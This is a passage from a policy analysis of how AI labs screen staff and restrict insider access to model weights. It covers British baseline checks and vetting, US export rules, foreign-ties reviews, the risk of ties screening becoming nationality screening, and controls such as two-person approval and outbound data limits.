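Some of the marks are debatable. The contribution record that the lab checked on a government website shows only who paid her contributions, though a strict reader might count it as confirming the five years of employment. Both co-authors left the company in 2023, so nobody outside China can describe her last two years there. The scholarship contract looks like the standard one, which normally requires recipients to return to China for two years, and she did return. The lab can't rule out a further promise outside the contract.

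Her unpublished work is the hardest to verify. The lab could ask her to describe it in detail, but a good answer might contain the Beijing company's trade secrets, and the lab could then face a lawsuit. It can reasonably ask which team she was on, who led it and whether any of the work was for the military or the police. The lab couldn't verify her answers, but if it later discovered that she had lied, it would have clear grounds to act.

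If the Beijing company suddenly answered the lab's letter and confirmed her dates and job title, only one of the twelve marks would change.

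## British screening without a clearance: the baseline standard and Trusted Research

Most British government jobs do not need a security clearance, so departments have long had to decide whom to trust without a full investigation. Since 2008 they have used a fixed minimum check, the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS). Civil servants, members of the armed forces, temporary staff, contractors and suppliers must pass it. The check does not use intelligence files, so a private lab can copy nearly all of it.

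### The four checks

The current text is version 7.0 of the UK Government's *Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) Policy* (2024), from June 2024. In September 2026, the Cabinet Office web page that carries it, *Government baseline personnel security standard* (2014), listed no later revision. The main change in 2024 requires employers to run the criminal-record check themselves rather than rely on data from security vetting.

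An employer makes a provisional offer, runs the checks and makes a formal offer only if the candidate passes. Personnel departments usually handle this process, but the UK Government (2024) also lets them outsource all of it, including the decision.

Candidates prove their identity with photographic identification and documents that show their name, date of birth and address. Staff inspect the documents themselves or use a government-approved digital service. If they use the service, they must still compare the photograph with the person who turns up for work. Every British employer must also carry out a right-to-work check by law, which for most foreign citizens is a search of the Home Office's online records.

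The employer must then verify at least the past three years of work or study, through tax records or references. It should also get evidence for any gaps totalling six months or more. It may accept a PDF of British tax records from the candidate, which is convenient but not very secure.

The criminal-record check covers only unspent convictions. Under British law, most convictions become "spent" after a set period without another offence, and most employers must then ignore them. An unspent conviction does not automatically rule anyone out. The employer considers how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and whether it matters for the job, so a fraud conviction would count for more in a finance post.

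### Time abroad and missing records

British criminal-record agencies can't see foreign records, so a clean British certificate is almost worthless for someone who arrived last month. The baseline standard therefore requires anyone who has lived overseas for six months or more in the past three years to supply at least one further document. This can be proof of residence, a reference from a foreign employer or university, a reference from a British body overseas, or a police certificate.

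This rule depends on where someone has lived, not on nationality. A British engineer back from a year in Shenzhen gets the same request as a Chinese colleague, whereas the Academic Technology Approval Scheme would exempt the British engineer. Nationality can still limit access after the check. In the civil nuclear industry, non-British staff who pass the baseline may not see material marked "UK Eyes Only", according to *Pre-employment screening and national security vetting* (2025), a guide from the nuclear regulator, ONR.

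The baseline standard does not say clearly what an employer must do when a police certificate is unobtainable. One paragraph lists police certificates, "where available", among several acceptable documents. Another says employers "shall" get an overseas check if the British one provides too little evidence. A third lets them hire the person anyway and manage the risk, for example when the person has limited British residence. In practice, the employer decides how much uncertainty to accept.

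ONR advises nuclear companies to consider a statutory declaration, a formal statement that it is a crime to falsify, if a certificate is impossible to get or if asking for one might endanger the candidate or the employer. This would suit a Uyghur researcher whose request to the police in Xinjiang might cause trouble for her relatives there. But a declaration adds no independent evidence, so the employer would still be relying on her word.

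The Cabinet Office says an employer that can't complete the baseline must manage the risk and record the details for audit. The UK Government's standard form is not much help with this, because it has spaces for nationality, referees, work history and extra checks but none for the remaining risk. The checker signs the form to certify that they have personally examined the documents and that the references and other information meet the requirements.

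A manager who accepts an incomplete check should attach a note. A useful note would list what information is missing, how the employer tried to get it, why it went ahead, who approved the decision, what limits apply to the new employee and when someone will review the case. Without the last two items, the note would explain the decision but not reduce the risk.

The baseline has no expiry date, and an employer can't withdraw it. Staff are normally checked again only if they change organization, return after more than a year away, have a time-limited right to work, or if they or someone else reports a change in their circumstances. For a researcher on a visa, the scheduled recheck covers her permission to work, not anything she may have agreed to since she arrived.

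### Why a new arrival can pass the baseline but not get a clearance

National security vetting is the British counterpart of the American clearance process. The UK Government's *National security vetting* guidance sets out several levels. The three most relevant here are the Counter Terrorist Check (CTC), Security Check (SC) and Developed Vetting (DV). All three require the baseline standard first and add a search of Security Service (MI5) records. The British government classifies its information as OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET.

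| Level | What it is for | Main additions | UK residence usually expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | OFFICIAL information | None | No fixed period |
| CTC | Sites, people or material at risk from terrorists | Questionnaire, spent convictions, MI5 records | At least 2 years |
| SC | Regular access to SECRET | The CTC checks plus credit history | 2 or 5 years, depending on the source |
| DV | Regular access to TOP SECRET | The SC checks plus a full review of finances and interviews with the applicant and referees | At least 10 years |

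Published figures for how long applicants must have lived in Britain differ. The *Careers* page of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, gives two years or more for CTC and SC and ten or more for DV. Under the institute's August 2026 advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, SC applicants should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years. The UK Government's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018), an older statement of vetting policy, gives a range of three to ten years across the levels. The government does not publish the policy that contains the exact requirements, so a lab can't rely on any of these numbers as a firm cut-off.

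Under the 2018 policy, residence matters because vetting officers need enough British history to search, though a lack of residence is not necessarily a bar. A recent arrival will have almost nothing in British credit and police records, whether or not she is honest. She can still pass the baseline standard, because employers may accept documents from abroad.

Vetting officers also ask about overseas connections, money, family relationships and people who might have significant influence over the applicant, according to *Vetting explained* from UKSV, the office that carries out the vetting. These questions are much closer to what a lab wants to know about a researcher from Beijing. The only comparable part of the baseline is a line about conflicts of interest from second jobs.

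A London lab can't get the higher levels of vetting for its staff just by paying for them. The Industry Security Assurance Centre's 2021 guide, *Industry Personnel Security Assurance*, sets out which companies may apply to sponsor staff. A company without an approved secure site needs defence contracts that call for vetted people, and must have at least 20 vetted people or show that it will have them within three years. Officials were already considering whether to count contracts with other departments. Like its American competitors, a lab that only wants to protect its own model weights can't sponsor staff for clearance.

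Staff at the AI Security Institute get access to frontier models before release. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. Every recruit must pass the baseline, and the institute strongly prefers people who are eligible for CTC, but not every role requires vetting. The British government therefore seems willing to let some people without a clearance work close to unreleased models. This is only weak support for a lab that wants to let such people work with model weights, since testing a model doesn't normally require a copy of its weights.

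### Guidance that a private lab can use

The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the part of MI5 that advises organizations on security, replaced the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure in 2023. NPSA's *Employment Screening* (2023) is for companies that run critical infrastructure, but others can use it. It advises employers to first assess what someone in a given role could damage, then choose a low, medium or high level of checks. A lab could use this approach to check everyone with access to its model weights more closely, regardless of where they were born.

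British Standard 7858 is a more rigid alternative. It began in the private security industry, where the regulator, the Security Industry Authority (SIA), requires its approved contractors to follow it. Other employers can adopt it or ask a screening company to meet it. NSI, which inspects security firms, notes in its *Technical Bulletin No 0049* (2019) that senior managers remain responsible for the screening even when they delegate it.

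| | Baseline standard | NPSA, high level | BS 7858 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History to verify | At least 3 years | At least 3 years, preferably 5 | At least 3 years |
| Gaps that need evidence | 6 months in total | Employer decides | More than 31 days |
| Financial check | No | Yes | Yes |
| When to finish | Before a formal offer | Before the first day if possible | Within 12 or 16 weeks of starting |

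The British Standard is stricter about gaps but allows screening to finish later, so a new employee could spend three months inside a lab before her checks are complete. Chenguang Gong, who took missile-detection designs from his employer, began copying files within three months of being hired. NPSA recommends completing the checks before the employee starts. If the business can't wait, it suggests temporary, managed access until the results arrive.

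NPSA's advice on foreign records is probably the most useful part for an AI lab. If an employer decides not to hire a candidate because it can't get enough assurance about their years abroad, NPSA says this "should not reflect on the honesty or integrity of the applicant". By contrast, the officials who run the Academic Technology Approval Scheme treat information they can't confirm as false. NPSA says the employer can also hire the person and apply security measures that match the uncertainty.

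NPSA covers those measures in a separate guide to ongoing personnel security, which means continuing to look for problems after someone has started and making it easy for staff to report them. Companies that sponsor vetted staff have to show that they do this. The Industry Security Assurance Centre expects them to have a register of insider risks, regular contact between the security and welfare teams, training, and a procedure for incidents. It recommends reviewing the register at least twice a year. Some vetted staff also have an annual appraisal in which they report changes in their lives and their manager can raise concerns. A lab can adopt any of these measures without permission, and they are the part of the British system most likely to help with someone like Linwei Ding, who began copying Google's designs three years after he joined.

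NPSA advises employers to give contractors, who are easy to overlook, the same screening as employees with the same access. It also advises exchanging photographs with the agency supplying them, to confirm that the person who arrives is the person the agency screened. Exchanging photographs costs almost nothing and would make it harder to send a substitute.

### Trusted Research and Secure Innovation

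Trusted Research is a government campaign to help universities work with foreign partners without giving away sensitive research. NPSA runs it with the National Cyber Security Centre. A university that follows the advice asks who a partner is and who controls it, where the money comes from, whether anyone has a conflict of interest, how else someone could use the results, and what data or code the partners will share. Participants at a workshop described in techUK's *Understanding trusted research* named people as only one of Trusted Research's concerns, alongside partnerships, data, outputs and legal compliance.

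A review therefore mainly examines a relationship, so a university might turn down a grant from a company with military customers without forming any view about the professor who applied for it. Under the University of St Andrews' *Trusted Research* guidance, staff can't conclude a research or funding agreement until they have dealt with these questions. Some funders want confirmation before they release money, so a department that ignores the process can lose its grant.

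Universities can also get advice about national security concerns in particular collaborations from the Research Collaboration Advice Team (2026), a government unit that opened its service in March 2022. It serves the research sector, so it is a less obvious source of help for a private lab.

The same two agencies wrote a version for companies, Secure Innovation, aimed mainly at technology start-ups. Its five principles are to know the threats and to secure the business environment, products, partnerships and growth. It applies the questions about partners to investors, suppliers and customers. For example, an investor may ask for technical details before investing, then keep them without putting in any money. Secure Innovation includes some advice on hiring as a company grows, but NPSA's screening guide has much more that a lab could use.

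Evidence that any of this works is thin. NPSA's *Trusted Research Evaluation Framework* (2024) announcement reports that 84% of institutions in a survey by the Association of Research Managers and Administrators had begun to change their processes because of the campaign. But a change as small as adding one question to a form could count. The announcement gives no figures on whether fewer secrets leaked or how many harmless projects were stopped. The framework lets universities assess themselves in seven areas, including governance, training and data. Another is impact evaluation, so universities may eventually produce better evidence. Comparable figures for companies are hard to find.

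### The researcher applies in London

Suppose the researcher from Beijing had applied to a private lab in London in March 2026, and the lab had run the baseline checks on her.

| Check | What the lab obtains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Passport, inspected in person | Pass |
| Right to work | Home Office online record, once she has a visa | Pass |
| Work since March 2023 | Leaving certificate, contribution and tax records; no reply from the company | Pass, with a note |
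| Six months caring for her father | Travel records and a family friend's reference | Pass, with a note |
| British criminal record | Nothing found, because she has never lived there | Uninformative |
| Chinese criminal record | Notarized police certificate | Pass |

She would probably get the job. The two former colleagues who can vouch for her left the Beijing company in 2023, so they can cover less than a year of the three-year window. The text would also allow a stricter manager to insist on a reference from the company and reject her when none came.

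If she moved to London in the summer of 2026, she would reach two years of residence in 2028, five in 2031 and ten in 2036. Until then she might struggle to get the higher clearances, even with a sponsor and an excellent record at the lab.

The three-year window also means that a lab doing only the minimum wouldn't have to verify her 2020 master's degree from Toronto or her 2018 bachelor's from Wuhan. NPSA's medium level would add the Toronto degree. A lab that hires people for their research training should check both, and the Wuhan degree is easy to verify on the Chinese education ministry's website.

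Four claims in her file rest on her word alone, and the baseline standard addresses only the one about the six months with her father. It also doesn't require anyone to ask about the terms of her state scholarship.

Trusted Research would apply if she wanted to finish a paper with her old team in Beijing. The lab would ask who pays that team, whether it has military customers, what code she would send and whether she still holds shares in the company. It could then approve the paper, limit what she shares or refuse the project, and she would keep her job in every case. This seems a better way to handle an ordinary professional tie than guessing her loyalties at an interview. But it depends on her telling the lab about the project, which an employee with a hidden obligation would have no reason to do.

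### Is a cheap check worth having?

The baseline is good at catching people using false identities, such as the North Korean programmers, if the employer compares the passport with its holder in person. Someone who invented a recent job would need a forged reference or tax record, and a careful employer would call the referee on a number it found itself. Lies about older jobs are more likely to go undetected, because employers need only check the last three years.

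Like other record checks, the baseline standard does little against a real engineer with a secret agreement. Its supporters could reply that full government vetting costs far more and also struggles to detect such people, as it did with Peter Williams, the former Australian intelligence employee.

The better argument for the baseline standard is that an employer can afford to run it on everyone. A lab then doesn't have to decide which nationalities look suspicious, and it also checks native-born applicants with false CVs. Most of the results are factual, so candidates can correct any errors, and employers should give them the chance.

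NPSA also thinks that telling applicants about the checks in advance has "significant deterrent value". That is plausible for crude fraud, since a dishonest applicant can easily apply somewhere with weaker checks, but nobody can count the people who were deterred from applying.

The same screening rules are harder for some applicants to meet than for others. An applicant who has always lived in London need only show a passport and British tax records, while a researcher from Beijing has to find a notary, pay for translations and ask a family friend to vouch for six months of her life. The Equality Act, Britain's main discrimination law, may require a lab to justify that difference. The lab can reduce the burden by starting early, accepting several kinds of evidence and paying the fees.

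## Reviewing a person's foreign ties instead of their nationality

British advice on joint research focuses on who pays a partner and what the partner receives in return. In a foreign-ties review, a lab asks similar questions about an employee: who abroad pays her, what she has promised them, and who could put pressure on her. The lab then uses the answers to decide what she may access. Supporters want this review to replace the cruder question of which passport she holds, but US export law still requires labs to ask that question first.

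### The deemed-export rule

Export law mostly covers goods and files that cross a border, but the deemed-export rule also treats releasing technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export. Showing someone a controlled design on a screen or explaining it in a meeting can count as a release. If a company would need a licence to send the design to China, it also needs one before letting a Chinese national in its US office see it.

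Two sets of regulations work this way, but they determine nationality differently. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, which cover commercial technology that may have military uses, go by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and related technical data, go by every citizenship a person holds or has ever held. If the researcher from Beijing had become a Canadian citizen, she would count as Canadian under the Commerce Department's rules but still as Chinese under ITAR. Neither set would apply to her if she had a US green card.

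Most work at an AI lab involves no controlled technology, but a model may produce some. Just Security argues that a frontier model's answer can count as controlled technology, depending on what it contains. The risk is highest with unreleased models, which are usually more capable and less restricted than the public versions. An employee who tests whether a model can help design a chemical weapon might receive controlled information from the model, even if no colleague gave her any. The government can also restrict access to a model directly, as it briefly did with two Anthropic models in June 2026.

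A lab that needs a licence applies for one researcher at a time. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that issues these licences, asks in its guidelines for a letter of explanation, a résumé, a technology control plan, and documents such as a passport and work authorization. Officials read the résumé for signs that the researcher might pass the technology to someone the licence does not cover. They can make approval conditional on the safeguards in the plan. Until they decide, the lab must keep the researcher away from the controlled work.

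Nationality matters at this stage because nationals of partner countries can receive some technology under licence exceptions, while Chinese nationals have no comparable exception. For arms data, the State Department's policy is to deny all licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security concludes that labs may have to exclude them from tests designed to draw weapons-related answers from a model, but not from access to models in general. A lab could therefore have to exclude a Chinese researcher from those tests even if a review of her ties found nothing of concern.

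### The technology control plan

A technology control plan is a written procedure that specifies who may access controlled technology and under what safeguards. Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have used these plans for decades. The table lists the six elements BIS looks for, with an example of how a lab might apply each.

| Element | Example in an AI lab |
|---|---|
| Management commitment | A senior executive signs the plan and can refuse access even when a project is late |
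| Physical security | Weapons-related tests take place in a room that only named staff can enter |
| Information security | The lab limits who can query an unreleased model and logs what they ask |
| Personnel screening | The lab checks immigration status, watch lists and, for some jobs, foreign ties |
| Training | Staff learn what they may not show a colleague without a licence |
| Self-evaluation | Someone regularly compares actual permissions with the plan and reports any violations |

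An aerospace company can log who opened which stored file, but an AI lab's internal model can also generate controlled information on demand. Just Security therefore recommends that labs log the model's inputs and outputs too. Labs also need to review the logs. Google logged file transfers, but it searched the records and found Linwei Ding's older uploads only after learning that he had presented himself as a start-up's chief executive at an investor conference.

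These plans exist to satisfy export law, so they leave gaps if a lab relies on them to protect its own secrets. An unpublished training method could be very valuable without being subject to export controls. The deemed-export rule also doesn't cover US citizens, such as Chenguang Gong, who took missile-detection designs from his employer. A lab can fill both gaps by applying the plan to everything it considers valuable and to everyone with access to it.

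### The "substantive contacts" test

The best-known official test of foreign ties comes from the arms regulations and was written for companies outside the United States. Foreign companies that received American arms technology once had to collect their employees' countries of birth and citizenship, and US allies objected on privacy and human rights grounds. The State Department's final rule, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011), created an alternative that companies could use from 15 August that year, according to *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide to the change.

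The current eCFR text of *§ 126.18 Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees* lets a foreign company that is already approved to receive unclassified arms technology share it with regular employees of other nationalities without asking the US government about each one. To guard against diversion, the company must either ensure that these employees hold a security clearance from the country where it is based, or have them sign a non-disclosure agreement and screen them for substantive contacts with restricted countries, including China, Iran and North Korea.

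Under the regulation, nationality does not in itself prohibit access. But if an employee has substantive contacts with certain listed countries, including China, the company must presume that she is a diversion risk unless the State Department decides otherwise. Substantive contacts include regular travel to a listed country, recent or continuing contact with its agents or nationals, and business relationships with people there. They also include keeping a home in the country, drawing a salary from it, showing continued allegiance to it, and any other act that suggests a risk of diversion.

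Suppose the researcher from Beijing had joined an arms company in Toronto instead of an American lab. She lived in Beijing until early 2026, drew a salary there until August 2025 and presumably still talks to her parents. On a literal reading of the test, she has several substantive contacts, as would almost any recent arrival from China. A colleague who was born in Beijing but left at age three might have none. An engineer from Ohio with a flat and a consulting contract in Shenzhen would have at least two. The test separates people whom a passport check would lump together, but it does little to help someone who has just left China.

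The exemption covers only foreign companies, so an American lab would still need a licence to show arms data to a Chinese national. Just Security treats the test as a template that labs could use for their own reviews. A lab that did so should probably drop the list of countries, which omits Saudi Arabia even though a Saudi official paid Ahmad Abouammo for information about Twitter users. The New York Times reported in December 2026 that Gulf states and corporate competitors also threaten American AI companies, according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026).

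### Which jobs call for a review

Reviewing everyone's ties in depth would be slow and intrusive, so both detailed proposals for AI labs match the depth of the review to the job. Under Just Security's scheme, most staff would have only the status and watch-list check. Staff who query unreleased models, or who run tests involving cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, would have their substantive contacts reviewed. The few who could move raw model weights or switch off a model's safeguards would complete the long questionnaire and be vetted continuously. The article does not set an interval for repeating the checks.

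*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) goes further. It is a draft voluntary standard from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that worked with security staff from the labs. The task force wants labs to be able to reach Security Level 5 by 2028 or 2029. That level means protection that could plausibly stop the most important operations of the world's most capable intelligence services.

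Under this approach, a lab would assign every position one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 to SenL-5, and review the assignment each year. SenL-1 is for staff with ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 is for the custodians of model weights. The levels in between depend on how much access a job gives to protected models and the systems that secure them.

| Level | What the lab adds | Rescreening |
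|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form, confidentiality agreement, periodic criminal checks, account audits | Every 18 months at SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Duty to report foreign contacts, limits on second jobs | Between the two |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and referees, notice of travel, two-person approval for critical operations | Between the two |
| SenL-5 | Intensive monitoring, special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving | Every 13 months |

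Only SenL-5 staff could enter the most secure areas without an escort, and they would have to go in pairs. A promotion to a higher level or a warning from the monitoring system would immediately trigger a new screening.

Frequent rescreening would have helped with someone like Ding, whom Google hired in May 2019. On a 13-month cycle, Google would have rescreened him in August 2022, three months after he began copying files and two months after a Beijing company emailed him about a job. The next review, in September 2023, would have come after he had spent five months in China and founded a company there. On an 18-month cycle, the first review after he began copying files would have been in November 2023, a month before Google caught him. He might have lied each time, but Google could have looked for his travel and his company.

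The two proposals disagree about the lower levels. Thiergart and colleagues would have everyone, even at SenL-1, complete a "Private SF-86", modelled on the questionnaire for federal clearance applicants. That treats native-born and foreign-born staff alike and would cover someone like Gong. It also means collecting details of debts, relatives and foreign friends from people who will never have access to the weights. A hostile state could use such a file to choose whom to approach. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. A lab would do better to reserve the long form for jobs with sensitive access, as Just Security suggests, but to require it of citizens in those jobs too.

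Neither proposal solves the problem of a history that nobody can check. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard, and they doubt that private vetting is sufficient against the most capable states. A later working version of the same rule, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, offers two ways to screen people with unescorted access to weights: the five-level scheme, or a formal partnership in which the government investigates and decides. The partnership is the stronger option according to the draft, but it may need new legislation.

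### How a review works

A review starts with a questionnaire. Asking about "foreign connections" invites a vague answer, whereas a person asked whether anyone outside the country has paid them in the past year has to answer truthfully or lie. Useful questions cover income, shares and property abroad, other jobs, unpaid positions, scholarship obligations, relatives who work for a government or army, and approaches from officials. Questions about talent programmes should cover applications and nominations as well as awards. Gong had been applying to Chinese programmes for almost a decade before his last employer hired him, and he might have been able to answer no if asked only about awards.

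Someone then compares the answers with public sources, such as papers, patents, company registers and university news pages, some of which will be in Chinese. An honest person may forget an unpaid university title, and the search can turn up a patent that belongs to someone else with the same name, so the lab should ask her about a mismatch before making a decision. If the lab hires an outside firm for the search, California law entitles her to notice and a copy of the report.

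The interview covers whatever is still unclear. An interviewer can ask the researcher from Beijing what she owes a former employer or what an official wanted when he called. Her answers also help the lab decide on mitigation, which means reducing the risk from a tie without excluding the person. Suppose she discloses the following ties. The details are invented.

| Tie | What the lab learns | Reasonable response |
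|---|---|---|
| Parents in Beijing | Both retired; no official has contacted them | No restriction; she knows whom to tell if that changes |
| State scholarship | The contract required two years in China, and she spent more than five | Keep a copy; no further action |
| Shares in her old company | Worth about $60,000 | She sells them before working on anything the company would want |
| Advice to her former manager | He pays her $500 a month | She stops before her first day |
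| Message from a talent-programme recruiter | She did not reply | She reports any further message |
| Unfinished paper with her old team | A university pays for the work | The lab reads the draft and decides what she may share |

The lab can verify few of these facts. It has the scholarship contract and may be able to find the shares in a register, but it depends on her word for the rest. The questionnaire is still useful because, although the lab cannot observe her loyalty, it may later find that one of her answers was false. If it learns that the monthly payments have continued, it can act on her breach of a written agreement about outside income without deciding whether she is a spy. An American who did the same would face the same consequence.

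Most known insiders turned after they were hired, so requiring employees to report new ties is probably more valuable than the first questionnaire. Abouammo received a luxury watch from a Saudi official a year after he joined Twitter. Prosecutors say Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, told a Saudi royal that he would leave once his stock vested. A rule about gifts would have covered the watch, but it is less clear that a rule would cover the messages. Many employees discuss other jobs with friends abroad, and a lab that required them to report every such conversation would soon have more reports than it could read. A duty to report only gifts, payments, approaches from officials and offers connected to a foreign government would be easier to follow.

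The duty should also apply to executives. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang's time as chief executive of Nvidia ended in November 2026 after he admitted an affair with an executive at another company. US officials reportedly believe China's Ministry of State Security had recruited her. China denies this, Huang has said he did not believe she was a spy, and Nvidia's board does not think company secrets were compromised. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that the warning signs of such an approach include a relationship that moves unusually fast, persistent questions about sensitive business and requests to meet influential colleagues. None of these signs depends on the target's nationality, and a review aimed at foreign-born engineers would not have detected them.

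### What the labs are known to do

The labs have said little about their reviews. In June 2024 the Financial Times reported that companies including Google and OpenAI had begun to screen staff and recruits more closely, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*. The investment firm Sequoia was encouraging some companies it backs to do the same. A year later the newspaper reported that OpenAI had made its vetting stricter as part of a wider effort to tighten security. That effort sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). These reports rely on unnamed sources and do not describe the questions asked or the standards applied.

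Ma reports how many people AI companies have hired for counterintelligence work, using data from the workforce tracker Revelio Labs compiled by Reuters. Anthropic hired nine in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026, and Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Most of the salaries are between $200,000 and $500,000. Some of these people probably track outside hackers and never review a colleague, so the figures are better evidence of how worried the companies are than of how they vet people.

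*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that watch its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent almost 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it has strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. Anthropic also warns in its stock-market filing that foreign states and competitors could pressure employees after they join, which a check at hiring would not prevent.

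People with that background know how foreign intelligence services recruit and what a worrying pattern looks like. Their former agencies could also search classified files and refuse anyone they had doubts about. A lab cannot easily do either, and a former investigator who still rejected people whenever in doubt, without classified files to consult, would end up rejecting people mainly for having lived abroad. No lab publishes how many people its reviews have turned down or why, so outsiders cannot tell whether this happens.

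### The government's offer to help

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defence, energy and intelligence agencies until 3 October 2026, a period of 120 days, to develop partnerships with willing AI companies. The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, shared intelligence about threats, joint security exercises and better protection for data centres. The vetting help is the main attraction because agencies could draw on files that labs lack. But it is optional, so an agency could meet the deadline without vetting anyone. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the vetting had begun, although agencies and labs might well keep such an arrangement quiet.

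There is some demand for vetting adapted to sensitive AI work. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the views of more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and elsewhere, includes it among the areas where companies and government should cooperate, but not among its ten most important priorities.

A government agency could help by running name checks. The lab would send it the names of people about to receive sensitive access, and the agency would search its files and send back a recommendation. This could catch someone like Ji Chaoqun, whose meetings with a Chinese intelligence officer would not appear in any record a lab can see. The agency would find nothing on most people, which would prove little about their foreign ties.

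A negative recommendation would be harder to handle. If the agency keeps its reasons secret, the lab cannot tell whether the recommendation is based on an intercepted message or a mistaken match on a common surname, and the employee cannot correct a mistake. The lab would also find it awkward to ignore the warning, so the recommendation could in effect become an official refusal that nobody can question. A lab that accepts the help should at least ask how confident the agency is, whether the concern is about the person or only about a relative or former employer, and whether tighter limits on access would address it.

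The government's commitment is also uncertain. The Trump administration has disbanded a strike force that the Justice and Commerce departments created to fight technology theft, according to IANS's account of the New York Times report. Vetting would involve different agencies, so the closure doesn't show that those agencies will withhold help. But a lab would be unwise to postpone its own reviews while it waits for that help.

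### Whether ties are nationality by another name

Critics can argue that these reviews exclude the same people as a nationality rule. Family, old friends, former employers and trips home all depend on where someone grew up. A researcher from Beijing will have most of these ties to China, and a researcher from Ohio will have almost none, even if neither has done anything wrong. The arms regulations are open to this criticism because they count continuing contact with a country's nationals, who usually include any relatives still living there.

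Suppose that in the imaginary lab with 2,000 staff, 90% of the 500 from country X have close relatives there, compared with 4% of everyone else. A review that flagged anyone with close relatives in X would flag 510 people, and 450 of them, or 88%, would be from X. It would also barely help find the insider among the 500, because the insider and the honest staff from X are about equally likely to have relatives there.

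Checking for undisclosed payments from abroad would give a different result. If 2% of the staff from X and 1% of the others had them, the review would flag ten people from X and 15 others. People from X would still be overrepresented, at 40% of those flagged compared with 25% of the staff, but 98% of the staff from X would pass. Because few honest people hide a foreign income, finding one would also raise the odds of a problem much more than finding a common tie would. All these percentages are made up, but common ties and rare, hidden ones do differ in this way.

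Supporters of the reviews reply that a person can explain a foreign tie and often end it, but cannot change where she was born. She can, for example, sell shares, give up a second job or show that a scholarship contract has run out. This argument is good for money, jobs and obligations, but much weaker for parents, because nobody should have to cut ties with them to work on a language model.

Few known technology thefts began with a threat to someone's family, and having parents in Beijing does not distinguish the one researcher an official will threaten from the hundreds he will not. Some security officials would say that a hostile state would use a researcher's parents as leverage, and that ignoring them throws away information. A lab can prepare for such threats without penalizing anyone by giving all staff a confidential person to call if someone threatens a relative, promising that they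 will not lose their jobs for calling, and requiring two people for any operation on the weights, so that a frightened employee who agreed to help could not do so alone.

That promise also affects whether the rest of the review works, because the review relies on honest answers. If staff see that a colleague lost her project after mentioning an uncle in the army, the next person with an uncle in the army will leave him off the form. People who disclose their ties would then look riskier than people who hide them, and the lab would learn about fewer ties each year.

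A lab can test whether its review has turned into a nationality rule by recording the reason for every restriction and comparing the results for people of different origins who applied for the same access. There will usually be too few cases for statistical analysis, so someone outside the security team should read the files. If a lab restricted eight people in a year, all of them born in China, and gave relatives as the only reason in six cases, it has been screening by nationality.

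## Limiting access when a history cannot be verified

A lab may confirm a researcher's degrees, ask about her foreign ties and still have only her own account of her last two years at a Beijing company. It can turn her down or hire her and limit what information she could take. Security staff call the second approach compartmentalized access, which means dividing systems and knowledge so that each person can reach only what their task requires.

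In the earlier formula for expected loss, screening is meant to lower the probability that someone is a malicious insider. The lab can only guess at that probability, but it decides the access term itself.

### What each measure stops

A need-to-know wall lets only the people working on a project open its documents, code and discussion channels. It stops staff from browsing data they have no reason to see, as prosecutors say Ali Alzabarah did at Twitter. It also makes leaks less likely. If one in 1,000 staff is an insider and 1,000 people know a training method, there is a 63% chance that at least one is an insider. If only 30 know it, the chance falls to 3%.

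Labs can limit access to model weights more strictly, because most people who use a model never need the file itself. A RAND report (2024) that drew on interviews with 32 experts recommends an interface that resists copying. Researchers submit questions or experiments and receive answers or measurements, while the weights stay on closely guarded servers. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues would let only tested and cryptographically signed code run next to the weights. Such an interface stops a lone employee from taking the weights, although she can still learn how the model behaves.

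Under two-person approval, nobody can reach or move the weights until a second person agrees. This stops an insider who acts alone, whether willingly or under threat, and an outsider who has stolen one employee's password.

Outbound data limits cap how fast information can leave the computers that hold the weights. They work because the files are so large. RAND reported in 2024 that frontier models were terabytes in size. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a two-terabyte model would take about four and a half hours to copy. At one megabit per second it would take six months, and someone would probably notice the transfer in that time. That connection could still carry about 20,000 words of text a second, which is ample for a research team but far too little for a popular chatbot. RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them very useful and nearly painless,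 while others thought them ineffective and severely disruptive.

An access log records who opened what and when. RAND recommends a log that staff can add to but not edit. A log can stop a theft only if someone reads it in time, which no one at Google did in Linwei Ding's case.

Separate rooms stop people from overhearing a meeting, photographing a screen or planting a microphone. Thiergart and colleagues propose banning wireless devices, cameras and microphones wherever staff can access protected models. RAND also recommends regular, thorough searches for unauthorized devices, such as the recorder hidden at OpenAI.

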